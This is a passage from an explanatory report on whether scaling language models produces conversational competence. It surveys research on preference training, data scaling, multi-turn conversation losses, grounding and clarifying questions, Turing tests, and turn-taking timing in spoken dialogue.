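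LaMDA therefore supports the narrow claim for sensible and interesting replies, but only the broad claim for safe and accurate ones. This is partly because web text contains plenty of unsafe and false statements, and a model that predicts the text well will learn to produce them.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI compared size with human feedback more directly. GPT-3 had trained only to predict text, and a likely continuation of a question is sometimes another question. Long Ouyang and colleagues tried to make it more helpful in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), using the following steps:

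1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model so that its answers got higher predicted rankings.

The researchers called the result InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers in about 85% of comparisons. The larger InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3 originally.

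This is strong evidence against the narrow claim if understanding means doing what the user wants. A model about 135 times larger did worse because its training had a different goal. But the experiment supports the broad claim, because feedback did not replace scale. The small InstructGPT had first learned to predict hundreds of billions of tokens, and the contractors' few tens of thousands of examples could not have taught it English. Larger versions of InstructGPT also did better than smaller ones.

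Most of the prompts were single requests, such as writing a story or summarising a text. The preferences are therefore little evidence about conversations in which the user changes their mind or misunderstands something. Later experiments tested such conversations over several turns.

### When more data lowered accuracy

Extra data could even harm pipeline assistants. Their makers keep adding functions, and each needs its own training examples. By 2021, Alexa had more than 80,000 skills (separate functions, many from outside developers). In *When More Data Hurts*, Stengel-Eskin, Platanios and colleagues (2022) studied how well a system learns a new function as the training data for its other functions grows.

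The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a classifier had to sort requests into 68 intents, such as playing the radio or asking about traffic. The researchers treated one intent at a time as new and gave it 30 examples, while increasing the whole training set from 750 examples to 18,000. In the second task, a model had to turn requests about calendars and colleagues into short programs. Each new function got 100 examples, and the training set grew from 5,000 to almost 120,000. The researchers tested five new intents and five new functions, and trained every model from scratch three times.

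Overall accuracy rose steadily as the classifier's training data grew, but accuracy on the new intent generally fell. On the second task, accuracy on a new function went up and down and often ended lower than it had been with less data.

The researchers tried two ways to offset the new function's growing rarity, which was the obvious explanation for the decline. They copied its 30 examples until there were 600 in a training set of 15,000, which kept their share constant. They also tried a training method that concentrates on whichever group of examples the model handles worst. Both sometimes raised accuracy on the new function, but neither reliably stopped the decline.

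The researchers found a better explanation in the wording of the requests. Examples for the function that finds a user's manager contain words such as "boss", "manager" and "supervisor". In a small training set, any request with one of these words probably needs that function. A larger set also contains requests such as "Add my manager's wife" and "Who has Tina as a boss", which need other functions. In the researchers' illustration, the chance that a request with one of these words needs the manager function drops from 100% to 60%, an effect they call source signal dilution.

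To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the misleading requests with others that contained none of the telltale words. The new function was still just as rare, but its accuracy fell much less as the data grew, and for several functions it rose. However, the classifier got worse at the kinds of request that had been removed. Users will still ask to invite their manager's wife, so removing such requests from the training data only moves the errors from the new function to those requests. With hundreds of functions, designers would also have to remove more and more data.

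The extra examples in the experiment were all for other functions, so the result does not show that more data is harmful in general. A company could have collected more examples for the new function, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that this would become increasingly expensive as a system grew. This is a problem for the narrow claim about pipeline assistants, because the usual way of extending them created a need for ever more labelled data.

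This is less of a problem for current language models. The systems in the experiment learned each function's purpose only from labelled examples, and they apparently relied on single words instead of working out how "manager" related to the rest of the sentence. A developer can describe a new function to a current language model in a sentence or two, and the model already distinguishes a manager from a manager's wife.

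### Learning language from sound

Most of the evidence so far comes from text, but people learn to converse from speech. Santiago Cuervo and Ricard Marxer asked whether a model could do the same in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024). They trained models to predict the next short unit of recorded sound, without any text. The tests included choosing the grammatical one of two spoken sentences and the sensible ending to a spoken story.

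Speech models with a lower loss scored better, as text models do, so their performance improved predictably with scale. But their command of grammar and meaning improved with computation up to three orders of magnitude more slowly than that of text models. This is probably because a speech model has to predict the speaker's voice, pace and accent as well as the words, and a single word can take up many units of sound. Training on simple children's stories read by a speech synthesiser improved the models' grasp of meaning, so the choice of data mattered as well as the amount.

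These results support the narrow claim in principle, because more of the same training would keep helping. But if each improvement takes so much more computation, nobody is likely to reach the level of a text model this way. Developers can avoid much of that computation by starting with a model that has already learned from text and then adding speech, though this is a change of method. Transcribing speech also discards some of what people use in conversation, such as a hesitation before bad news.

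### How much speech does a learner need?

Children learn to talk from far less speech than machines do. Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, writes in *Whither the Priors for (Vocal) Interactivity?* (2022) that a competent ten-year-old speaker has heard only about ten thousand hours of speech, while a modern speech recogniser trains on hundreds of thousands or even millions of hours.

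In 2003 Moore estimated how much data a speech recogniser would need to match a human listener. He used published results on how errors fell as training data grew, and extended the trend to human accuracy. His estimate was far more speech than anyone hears in a lifetime. At a child's rate of about a thousand hours a year, an eighty-year-old has heard roughly 80,000 hours.

OpenAI later trained its Whisper recogniser, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings from the internet, more than eight such lifetimes. Its developers found that it was nearly as accurate as people and coped nearly as well with unfamiliar recordings. It matched another recogniser's score on a standard test of people reading aloud, but made about half as many errors on other collections of recordings. The prediction behind the scaling claim was therefore largely correct for transcription.

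But better methods can also bring a system to human accuracy. In 2016 a Microsoft system roughly matched professional transcribers on a standard collection of telephone conversations, after training on only about 2,000 hours of transcribed calls. The system was tuned for that kind of call and would have done worse elsewhere. Still, its result shows that extending an old trend can mislead, because doing so assumes that methods stay the same. The estimate of the model size needed for WinoGrande was wrong for the same reason.

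Moore attributes the gap between children and machines to machine learning's lack of priors, the built-in constraints that people have inherited through evolution. He argues that people's stilted exchanges with talking robots come from the same lack of basic principles, and that neither practice by users nor more machine learning will fix them. The comparison of hours is not enough to establish this, because a child also sees what people are talking about and gets responses from them. A learner that needs a hundred times as much data can also still succeed if that much data is available.

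The difference is even larger for language models. Ten thousand hours of speech at 150 words a minute contain 90 million words, and LaMDA trained on over 17,000 times as many. It still learned to write sensible replies, because the web contains enough text. Recordings of natural face-to-face conversation are much scarcer, so a machine's need for more data could become a limit there.

### The faster fall in loss in 2026

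Companies rarely publish the loss of their best models, so for several years outsiders could not tell whether prediction was still improving. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, progress in prediction is the best measure of progress in AI.

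OpenAI measured the loss of base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no training on feedback. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's, because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

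Two days later the AI evaluation organisation METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and would take less than one at the new rate.

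Under the scaling formula, each tenfold increase in data or parameters reduces the loss by less than the last, so one would expect the loss to fall more slowly over time. For it to fall faster, OpenAI must have increased its computation much more quickly than before, found better methods, or both.

The size of the change is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz also notes that the test sample was small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Anthropic's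 loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it benefited from two years of ordinary research at once and also had a large amount of unused computing power to apply. Part of the steep fall would then be delayed progress, and the rate might not last. The commenter does not claim to know that this is true. The explanation would fit the unusually flat years before 2026, but the published losses alone cannot confirm it, because OpenAI did not say how much computation each model used.

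### Better abilities at the same loss

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, although it came nearly three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss. On an index of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

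Jared Kaplan, whose team measured the early scaling laws, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training, but loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Techkoll, he adds that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities with almost no change in loss.

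The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, but two capability indices, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, showed no break in trend at that point. As a possible explanation, researchers at METR suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, as well as in loss. A company could improve one while the other stands still, so an index that depends on both might rise steadily even though the loss does not fall steadily.

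The years when prediction stayed flat are good evidence that further training can greatly improve a model without improving its predictions, much as InstructGPT had suggested. This favours the broad scaling claim. The fall in loss in 2026 shows that prediction could still improve. But OpenAI measured prediction on code, and the indices cover general capability, so these figures don't show how much better the models became at conversation. A company could find out by measuring the loss on transcripts of natural talk and having people rate the same models' conversations, as Google did with Meena.

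### Better methods or greater quantity

Even where loss or test scores improve, more data and compute are only part of the cause. Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates of how fast this happens. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Another study found a gain of about three times a year, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about four times.

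Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate improvements in data from improvements in models. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations, such as a 2019 design with 2025 data. They tested these models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

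The gain from data in this result came largely from better text rather than more of it, since a fixed amount of computation limits how much text a model can be trained on. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The later collections drew on far more of the web but were also filtered much more carefully, in some cases with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model. People who make the scaling claim usually treat data as something to collect more of, and overlook this kind of improvement.

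Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from almost anything. Their experiment may also understate the value of better model designs, because some improvements bring large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network on each token, might save only about 10% in a small training run but make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A researcher who tested the method on small models would see almost no benefit, while tests on large models would show a big gain that depended on the scale as well as the method.

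There is therefore no single correct way to divide the progress between methods and quantity. Patel and Han suggest that the main contribution of model research may have been to make larger amounts of computation usable at all. As models grow, training often fails because the calculations become unstable, memory runs out, or the process becomes too slow to finish. This makes the narrow claim hard to test in its purest form, since a developer who kept the 2019 design and added only data and computation might never manage to train a model of today's size.

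## Experiments on language models in written conversation

The InstructGPT comparison used mostly single requests, but people in conversation often make a request bit by bit, and the listener has to put the pieces together. In 2025 researchers measured how much worse language models do when they receive a request this way.

### The same task at once or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 tasks from existing tests into short messages. In one task, a boy named Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 for a fight with his sister, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready. Four more messages mention the fight, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and, last, the melting. A model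 that answers just before the last message will probably say three hours and then have to change its answer.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one piece per message and reworded it to suit the conversation. Software marked each answer, and the conversation ended when the model being tested got the task right or the user ran out of pieces. A model could therefore give several wrong answers and still earn full marks. As a check, the researchers also sent all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.

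They tested 15 models on six kinds of task and simulated over 200,000 conversations. With the bulleted list, the models kept 95% of the scores they got with the original request, so splitting the tasks had lost little information. When the pieces came in separate messages, scores fell by 39% on average. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, are typical:

| Task | Original request | Bulleted list | Separate messages |
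|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Giving commands to software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Models that reason step by step before answering did no better than the others. Unlike in the other tasks, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German text about as well when the user sent it two sentences at a time as when they got it all at once. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of the previous ones, whereas the melting snowballs change the whole answer to Jay's problem. The models seem to have more trouble with revising an answer than with long conversations as such.

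### Lost ability or lost reliability

Laban and colleagues use an invented example to show that a model's average score can fall because the model has become less capable or because it has become less reliable. When the model gets whole requests, it solves nine tasks out of ten every time and always fails the tenth, so it averages 90%. When the requests come in pieces, its average drops to 60%. It may now solve six tasks every time and never solve the other four, in which case it has lost the ability to do three tasks. Or it may solve each of the original nine in six or seven runs out of ten, in which case it can still do all nine, but not reliably.

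To separate the two, the researchers ran every task ten times. They defined aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of those runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If the invented model fails three of its nine tasks in every run, its aptitude falls from 90 to 60 and its unreliability stays at 0. If it still solves all nine, but only in some runs, its aptitude stays at 90 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 90. For the real models, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. A good run and a bad run of the same task differed by about 50 points.

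These measures are crude. On tasks that software marks as right or wrong, a model needs only two successes in ten runs to score full aptitude, and only two failures to score maximum unreliability. If a model went from eight successes to two, neither number would change. Part of what the researchers call unreliability is therefore an ordinary drop in success rate. Their results do show that the models could still solve many of the tasks in conversation at least occasionally.

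Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words helped mainly when they received the whole request at once. GPT-4o's unreliability then fell from 17.8 to 2.8. When requests came in pieces, unreliability stayed around 30, probably because even a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### What newer models lose

Laban's team later repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%. It shrank most in writing Python programs, where some models lost only 10–20%.

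Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same six kinds of task on five models in a study from September 2026. The table gives the average loss in points out of 100:

| Model | Points lost when the request came in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% fewer points than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from two years earlier. Comparisons between studies are less reliable. GPT-4o lost 19 points here but about 28 in the original experiment, so the set-up matters a great deal.

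The loss was smaller still on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, connected ten models to search systems and simulated 1.5 million conversations. The models' scores fell by 11.7% on average when the question came in pieces. A high score on whole questions didn't guarantee a small loss in conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma-4-31B, a smaller Google model that ranked fifth on whole questions, lost only 0.7.

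Handa and Azad also found that conversation was only part of the cause. Without a search system, the models lost 4.0 points, 2.5 from rewording the question as a list of clues and 1.5 from spreading the clues over several messages. The models also had trouble combining evidence across messages. Even when the search system had found every document the model needed, answers were 11.6 points worse if the question had come in pieces.

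Scores also fall in tests with more natural follow-up questions, but these declines are harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions that real patients asked in online threads. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups. In *ToolTurns* (2026), where models use software to carry out requests, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups. The follow-ups may have been harder, since neither test asks the same question both as an opening question and as a follow-up. *ToolTurns* warns that its automated judge had no access to evidence from earlier in the dialogue, which may have lowered the later scores.

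### Why models get lost

Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too soon. In the programming and maths tasks, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first tried to answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it first tried in the last fifth. As more information arrived, the models tended to patch their old answers instead of starting again, and even their correct programs were 27% longer than the ones they wrote when given the whole request at once.

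This suggests that a model's own earlier replies mislead it. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer the final message again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average loss. Individual replies sometimes mattered much more. The researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and in 64% of them at least one replacement improved the result. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of these improvements were probably luck, but on the one model where they compared replacements with plain reruns, replacements did better.

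Reminding the model of what the user has said helps more. When the user repeated every piece in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 for whole requests. A real user would first have to notice that the model was lost.

None of these experiments tested people in the model's place. If someone asked a person how long it will be before Jay is ready, the person would probably say "Ready how?" But people jump to conclusions too, and recordings of sales calls contain plenty of wrong assumptions and rambling, so it is unclear how much of the loss is specific to machines. Laban and colleagues think that their simulation understates the problem, because real users change their minds and get frustrated. But a real user may also correct the model by saying "no, you've forgotten the melting", which the simulated user was not designed to do.

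### How seldom models check

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) studied how often language models use grounding acts, which are moves that build common ground in a conversation. These include asking for clarification (such as "Ready how?"), showing that one has understood, and following up on what the other person said. The term is unrelated to symbol grounding. They took conversations between people, stopped at various points, and had language models write the next turn. On average, the models' turns were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act than what the person had actually said.

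The researchers also found that training on human preferences made grounding acts rarer. This makes sense if raters compare a reply that answers a message with one that asks a question. The answer looks more helpful, even if it relies on a guess that will cause trouble later in the conversation.

A follow-up, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), examined logs of people using assistants. According to Laban and colleagues' summary, people were about 15 times as likely as models to ask follow-up questions. Early failures to establish common ground also predicted later breakdowns, but they may not have caused them, since a confusing request could lead to both.

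The human rate may also not be the right target. Someone typing to an assistant can reread the conversation, and may not want to see "Right, I see" before every answer. But when a detail is missing, the model has to guess unless it asks a clarifying question. It can't learn from training data how many snowballs this user's friend wants. With more data, it could still learn when to ask, if its training rewards asking.

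### Training for the whole conversation

One remedy is to reward a reply for how the conversation turns out. Shirley Wu and colleagues did this in 2025 with CollabLLM, which uses a simulated user during training to continue the conversation after each candidate reply and bases the reward on the result. In a study with 201 people, users were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model and spent 10.4% less time on their tasks. The method predates the experiment by Laban and colleagues, so these results don't show how much of that gap it would close.

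Rewarding whole conversations is difficult, because one score at the end does not show which of many replies deserves the credit. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, avoid this problem by having a model learn from itself:

1. The model trains on example conversations in which the assistant waits, or asks for a missing detail, until it has everything it needs.
2. One copy of the model gets a maths problem as a single list, and another gets it in pieces.
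3. Training adjusts the copy that got the pieces until its probabilities for each word of the final answer are close to those of the copy that got the list.

Before this training, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters lost at least 31% of their score when problems came in pieces. Afterward, they reached 92–100% of the scores they had originally achieved with the list. With a little more training, they also recovered most of the loss on database queries and software commands.

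These models are small by current standards, and they closed most of the gap without getting larger. They could already solve the problems but tended to answer before they had all the facts. This supports the broad scaling claim over the narrow one. However, the test makes waiting unusually safe, because the simulated user always supplies every detail eventually. A real user may not know that a detail is missing, and a model that waits too long for it would be no use to them.

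Developers can also change the model's input without changing the model. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), software edits the conversation history before it reaches the model. On problems that GPT-5-mini often failed, this closed 80% of the gap in maths and 84% in programming. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models fail in these conversations because they mistake what the user intends, not because they lack the ability to do the task.

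### "A lady of a certain age"

Users do not always state their intention. In a recorded call to a holiday company, a woman begins by explaining why she is phoning instead of using the website, and describes herself as a lady of a certain age. The salesperson laughs sympathetically and lets her go on, and she soon says that she is trying to make a booking. Conversation analysts call her opening a pre-sequence, a turn that prepares for another. People often ask "Do you sell stamps?" in the same way, before asking for some.

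In a comparison published in 2026, three specialists in conversation analysis and conversation design gave the woman's explanation to two versions of a bank's chatbot and to an OpenAI language model. The older chatbot did not understand and suggested starting another chat or phoning the bank. The 2025 version asked her to try again. The language model understood that she was having trouble with the website and wanted help. It wished her good evening, told her not to worry, sympathised with her about websites and assured her that she had come to the right place. It then invited her to rest her eyes and offered to handle everything before asking where she wanted to go and when.

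One remark and three replies are too few to show how often either kind of system succeeds. The comparison was also uneven. The remark came from a call about holidays, which the designers of a bank's chatbot had no reason to plan for, whereas the language model asked about her destination, so it had presumably received some information about the setting. Still, the example shows that a language model can respond sensibly to a hint that a designer might never have written an intent for.

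The length of the model's reply is a different kind of problem. The salesperson laughed briefly, which let the woman continue, while the model gave her long reassurance she had not asked for. A designer could probably shorten the reply with one line of instructions, but it would be harder to teach the model when a laugh is enough.

### Passing for a person

In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then chose which was the person. A machine indistinguishable from a person would be chosen half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was chosen 73% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56%. GPT-4o was chosen 21% of the time, slightly less than the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, at 23%.

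The two successful models had instructions to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time. Its ability to follow a conversation was the same in both cases, so the difference came mainly from its manner. Judges also found ELIZA at least as human as GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can discuss almost anything and ELIZA mostly turns the user's own words into questions. The test is therefore a poor measure of conversational competence, though GPT-4.5 could hardly have won so often if it had kept losing track of what the judge was saying.

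Albert and colleagues, who also studied Google Duplex, object to ELIZA-style tests, arguing that they encourage people to see agency in even the simplest programs. Their own test covers one practice at a time, and a machine could pass it without anyone mistaking it for a person.

### How much of the understanding comes from the user

Dingemanse (2026), in *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, groups language models with horoscopes, divination and ELIZA as things that people have long consulted and interpreted. People are very good at making sense of what they take to be a reply. He argues that the models' fluent output, overconfidence and chat format exploit this ability, so that users credit the machine with sense they have supplied themselves. The Loebner Prize judge who apologised to a chatbot for the chatbot's irrelevant remark was supplying sense in this way.

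Pope's *Why ChatGPT still can't hold a conversation* describes research by Ryan Ka Yau Lai, a linguist at the University of Georgia, who found that users move between treating ChatGPT as a partner and treating it as a tool. One user greeted ChatGPT with "Hey" and made a request, then, after the reply, repeated almost the whole request with one word changed. A person would have needed only the changed word. Later, the user dropped the greeting and ordered a correction. Lai attributes the difficulty with conversation to training models "to produce text, not to converse".

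If users supplied all the understanding, though, it would make little difference which machine they talked to. Jones and Bergen's judges were equally free to interpret ELIZA and GPT-4.5 charitably, but they judged GPT-4.5 to be human about three times as often. Software can also check some of the evidence without a charitable reader, such as whether a program solves a user's problem or whether Jay's snowballs take five hours. And people constantly interpret each other generously, as the customer does with "First or second class?", but no one concludes from this that the shopkeeper understood nothing.

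Dingemanse's argument is stronger against evidence based only on people's impressions, such as a Turing test or a satisfaction survey. It also explains why a conversation can feel better than it is, since a user who silently fills a gap may never find out that the model misunderstood.

### Which failures are shrinking

The loss from receiving a request in pieces is getting smaller, though not in every new model. When Laban's team repeated the experiment, models from GPT-5 onward lost less on average than the original 15, and the loss was modest on some programming tasks. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 lost less than the older GPT-4o, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, also newer, lost more. The newer models differ in both scale and training, so these results don't show how much each contributed. Gemma-4-31B's small loss on document questions suggests that size is not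 the main factor.

Models' habits of answering too early, asking too few questions and writing overly long replies come more directly from how developers train them. Preference training made grounding acts rarer, and a different kind of training taught small models to wait before answering. Developers could probably reduce these failures considerably if they rewarded good conversations as consistently as they reward good answers. They may have commercial reasons not to, since users who ask a quick question might resent being asked one in return.

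Some failures persist in strong models from 2026. *Hy-MultiTurn* (July 2026) tests models on conversations, including one in which a cat owner wants flowers. Grok 4.5 accounted for the cat and identified lilies as poisonous to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to them. In another conversation, the user changed a price several times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an outdated one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 handled changing information more reliably, so better training or design may fix this too. All the models struggled with "action suppression", roughly the ability to recognize when not to do something. Scores ranged from 49.8% to 64.8%, a much narrower range than for the other skills, which suggests that whatever made some models better at the other skills did little for this one.

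Inconsistency has also persisted. In Handa and Azad's experiment, the models' best runs were nearly as good in conversation as with whole questions, but the gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%. For Gemma-4-31B, the gap nearly doubled, although its average performance hardly changed. A user sees only one run at a time and cannot tell from a fluent reply whether it is a good one.

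## Turn-taking and timing in spoken conversation

In a written conversation, people end a turn by pressing a key, and a model can take several seconds to answer without seeming reluctant. In speech, people use words, tone and pauses to work out whose turn it is, and they also read meaning into the pauses, such as reluctance. Text leaves out most of these cues, so a model would learn little about them from more text. Recordings contain them, but suitable recordings are scarce.

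### How quickly people answer

Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, used video recordings to measure how long people took to answer yes-or-no questions in ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. The average was 208 milliseconds. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469. In all ten languages, people avoided talking at the same time, kept silences short, and confirmed something faster than they denied it.

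Other samples give different averages. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages in which the average gap was only 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 750 milliseconds before 62 answers in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language. Short gaps are therefore very common, but the average varies between communities.

A speaker needs at least 600 milliseconds to prepare one new word, so someone who started preparing only when the other person stopped could not answer within 200 milliseconds. Levinson and Torreira (2015) conclude in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* that listeners predict how a turn will end and prepare their reply while the other person is still talking. The prediction can be wrong. In one of their examples, a listener took "biscuits" to be the last word, began to speak,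 and talked over "and cheese".

The phoneticians Mattias Heldner and Jens Edlund had objected that 41–45% of gaps between turns last longer than 200 milliseconds, which might be long enough for a listener simply to react to the silence. Levinson and Torreira reply that listeners can't recognise a silence until it has lasted about 200 milliseconds, because some consonants contain silences almost that long. Choosing between just two prepared replies then takes about another 350 milliseconds. A person who waited for silence would therefore need around 550 milliseconds to reply, yet 70–82% of replies come within 500. Listeners may still react to cues just before the end of a turn, such as a change of pitch on the last syllable.

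### Silence and tone as part of the message

A patient asked whether a treatment would prevent having children and took the doctor's 3.2-second silence as a yes. That silence was about 15 times the average gap between turns that Stivers and colleagues measured. In a telephone call that Levinson and Torreira quote, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers his own question with "Probably not." They report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome responses.

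The meaning of a pause can depend on the question before it. Someone who pauses for three seconds after "What's 17 times 24?" is probably working out the answer. The meaning of a tone also depends on context. A level tone at the end of an English phrase usually means that the speaker will go on, but in "Are you leaving, or..." it can invite the other person to answer. A machine therefore has to interpret pauses and tone together with the words.

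### Three ways to decide when to speak

Suppose a caller tells a restaurant's automated service, "I'd like a table for... four, on Friday", and pauses for 0.9 seconds after "for".

The simplest design uses a speech detector and treats the turn as finished after a set period without speech, then requests a reply. OpenAI's default period for its GPT Realtime voice model is 500 milliseconds. With that setting, the software would request a reply halfway through the caller's pause, and the service would start talking at about the moment the caller said "four". A longer period would prevent this but delay every reply. No setting works well, because people's pauses within their own turns are longer than the gaps between turns, by about 25% in one large sample.

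Very different kinds of model can wait for silence before replying. The original ChatGPT voice mode transcribed the user's speech, sent the text to a language model and read out the answer. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound within a single model, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), it still relied on silence and sometimes interrupted people who had only paused.

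A second design adds a small model that repeatedly estimates how likely it is that the caller is about to finish their turn. After "a table for" the estimate should be low, and after "on Friday" it should be high enough for the software to request a reply. One method, voice activity projection, learns from unlabelled recordings of two people by predicting which of them will be speaking over the next couple of seconds. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems and found this method the best. It detected 84.5% of turn endings, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds, so it mostly recognised endings shortly after they happened, and the larger model still had to produce an answer after that.

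The third design listens and speaks at the same time, which engineers call full duplex. Moshi, released in 2024 by the French laboratory Kyutai, was an early example. It works in steps of 80 milliseconds:

1. Moshi receives the latest slice of the user's sound.
2. It predicts the next slice of its own sound, along with the text of any word it is starting to say.
3. If it is not talking, the predicted sound is silence and a filler symbol takes the place of the text.
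4. Both slices become part of the input for the next step.

Moshi doesn't need a separate component to detect the end of the caller's turn. It should stay silent during the pause after "for" if silence is what usually follows. It can also say "mm-hm" while the caller is talking. Conversation analysts call this a backchannel, a sign of attention that does not claim the turn. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives Moshi's delay as about 200 milliseconds in practice, close to the human average.

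OpenAI adopted full duplex for GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the default in ChatGPT in July 2026. The model chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It passes difficult questions to a stronger text model and keeps the conversation going until the answer arrives.

### How much conversation there is to learn from

To learn from an overlap, a full-duplex model needs to know which sound came from which person. The best recordings therefore have a separate channel for each speaker. Bastani and Modarressi (2026), in *People Making Conversation*, list the main research collections of conversation between two people:

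| Collection | Approximate hours | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Seamless Interaction | Over 4,000 | In person, only partly spontaneous |
| Fisher | 1,960 | Telephone |
| CANDOR | 850 | Video calls |
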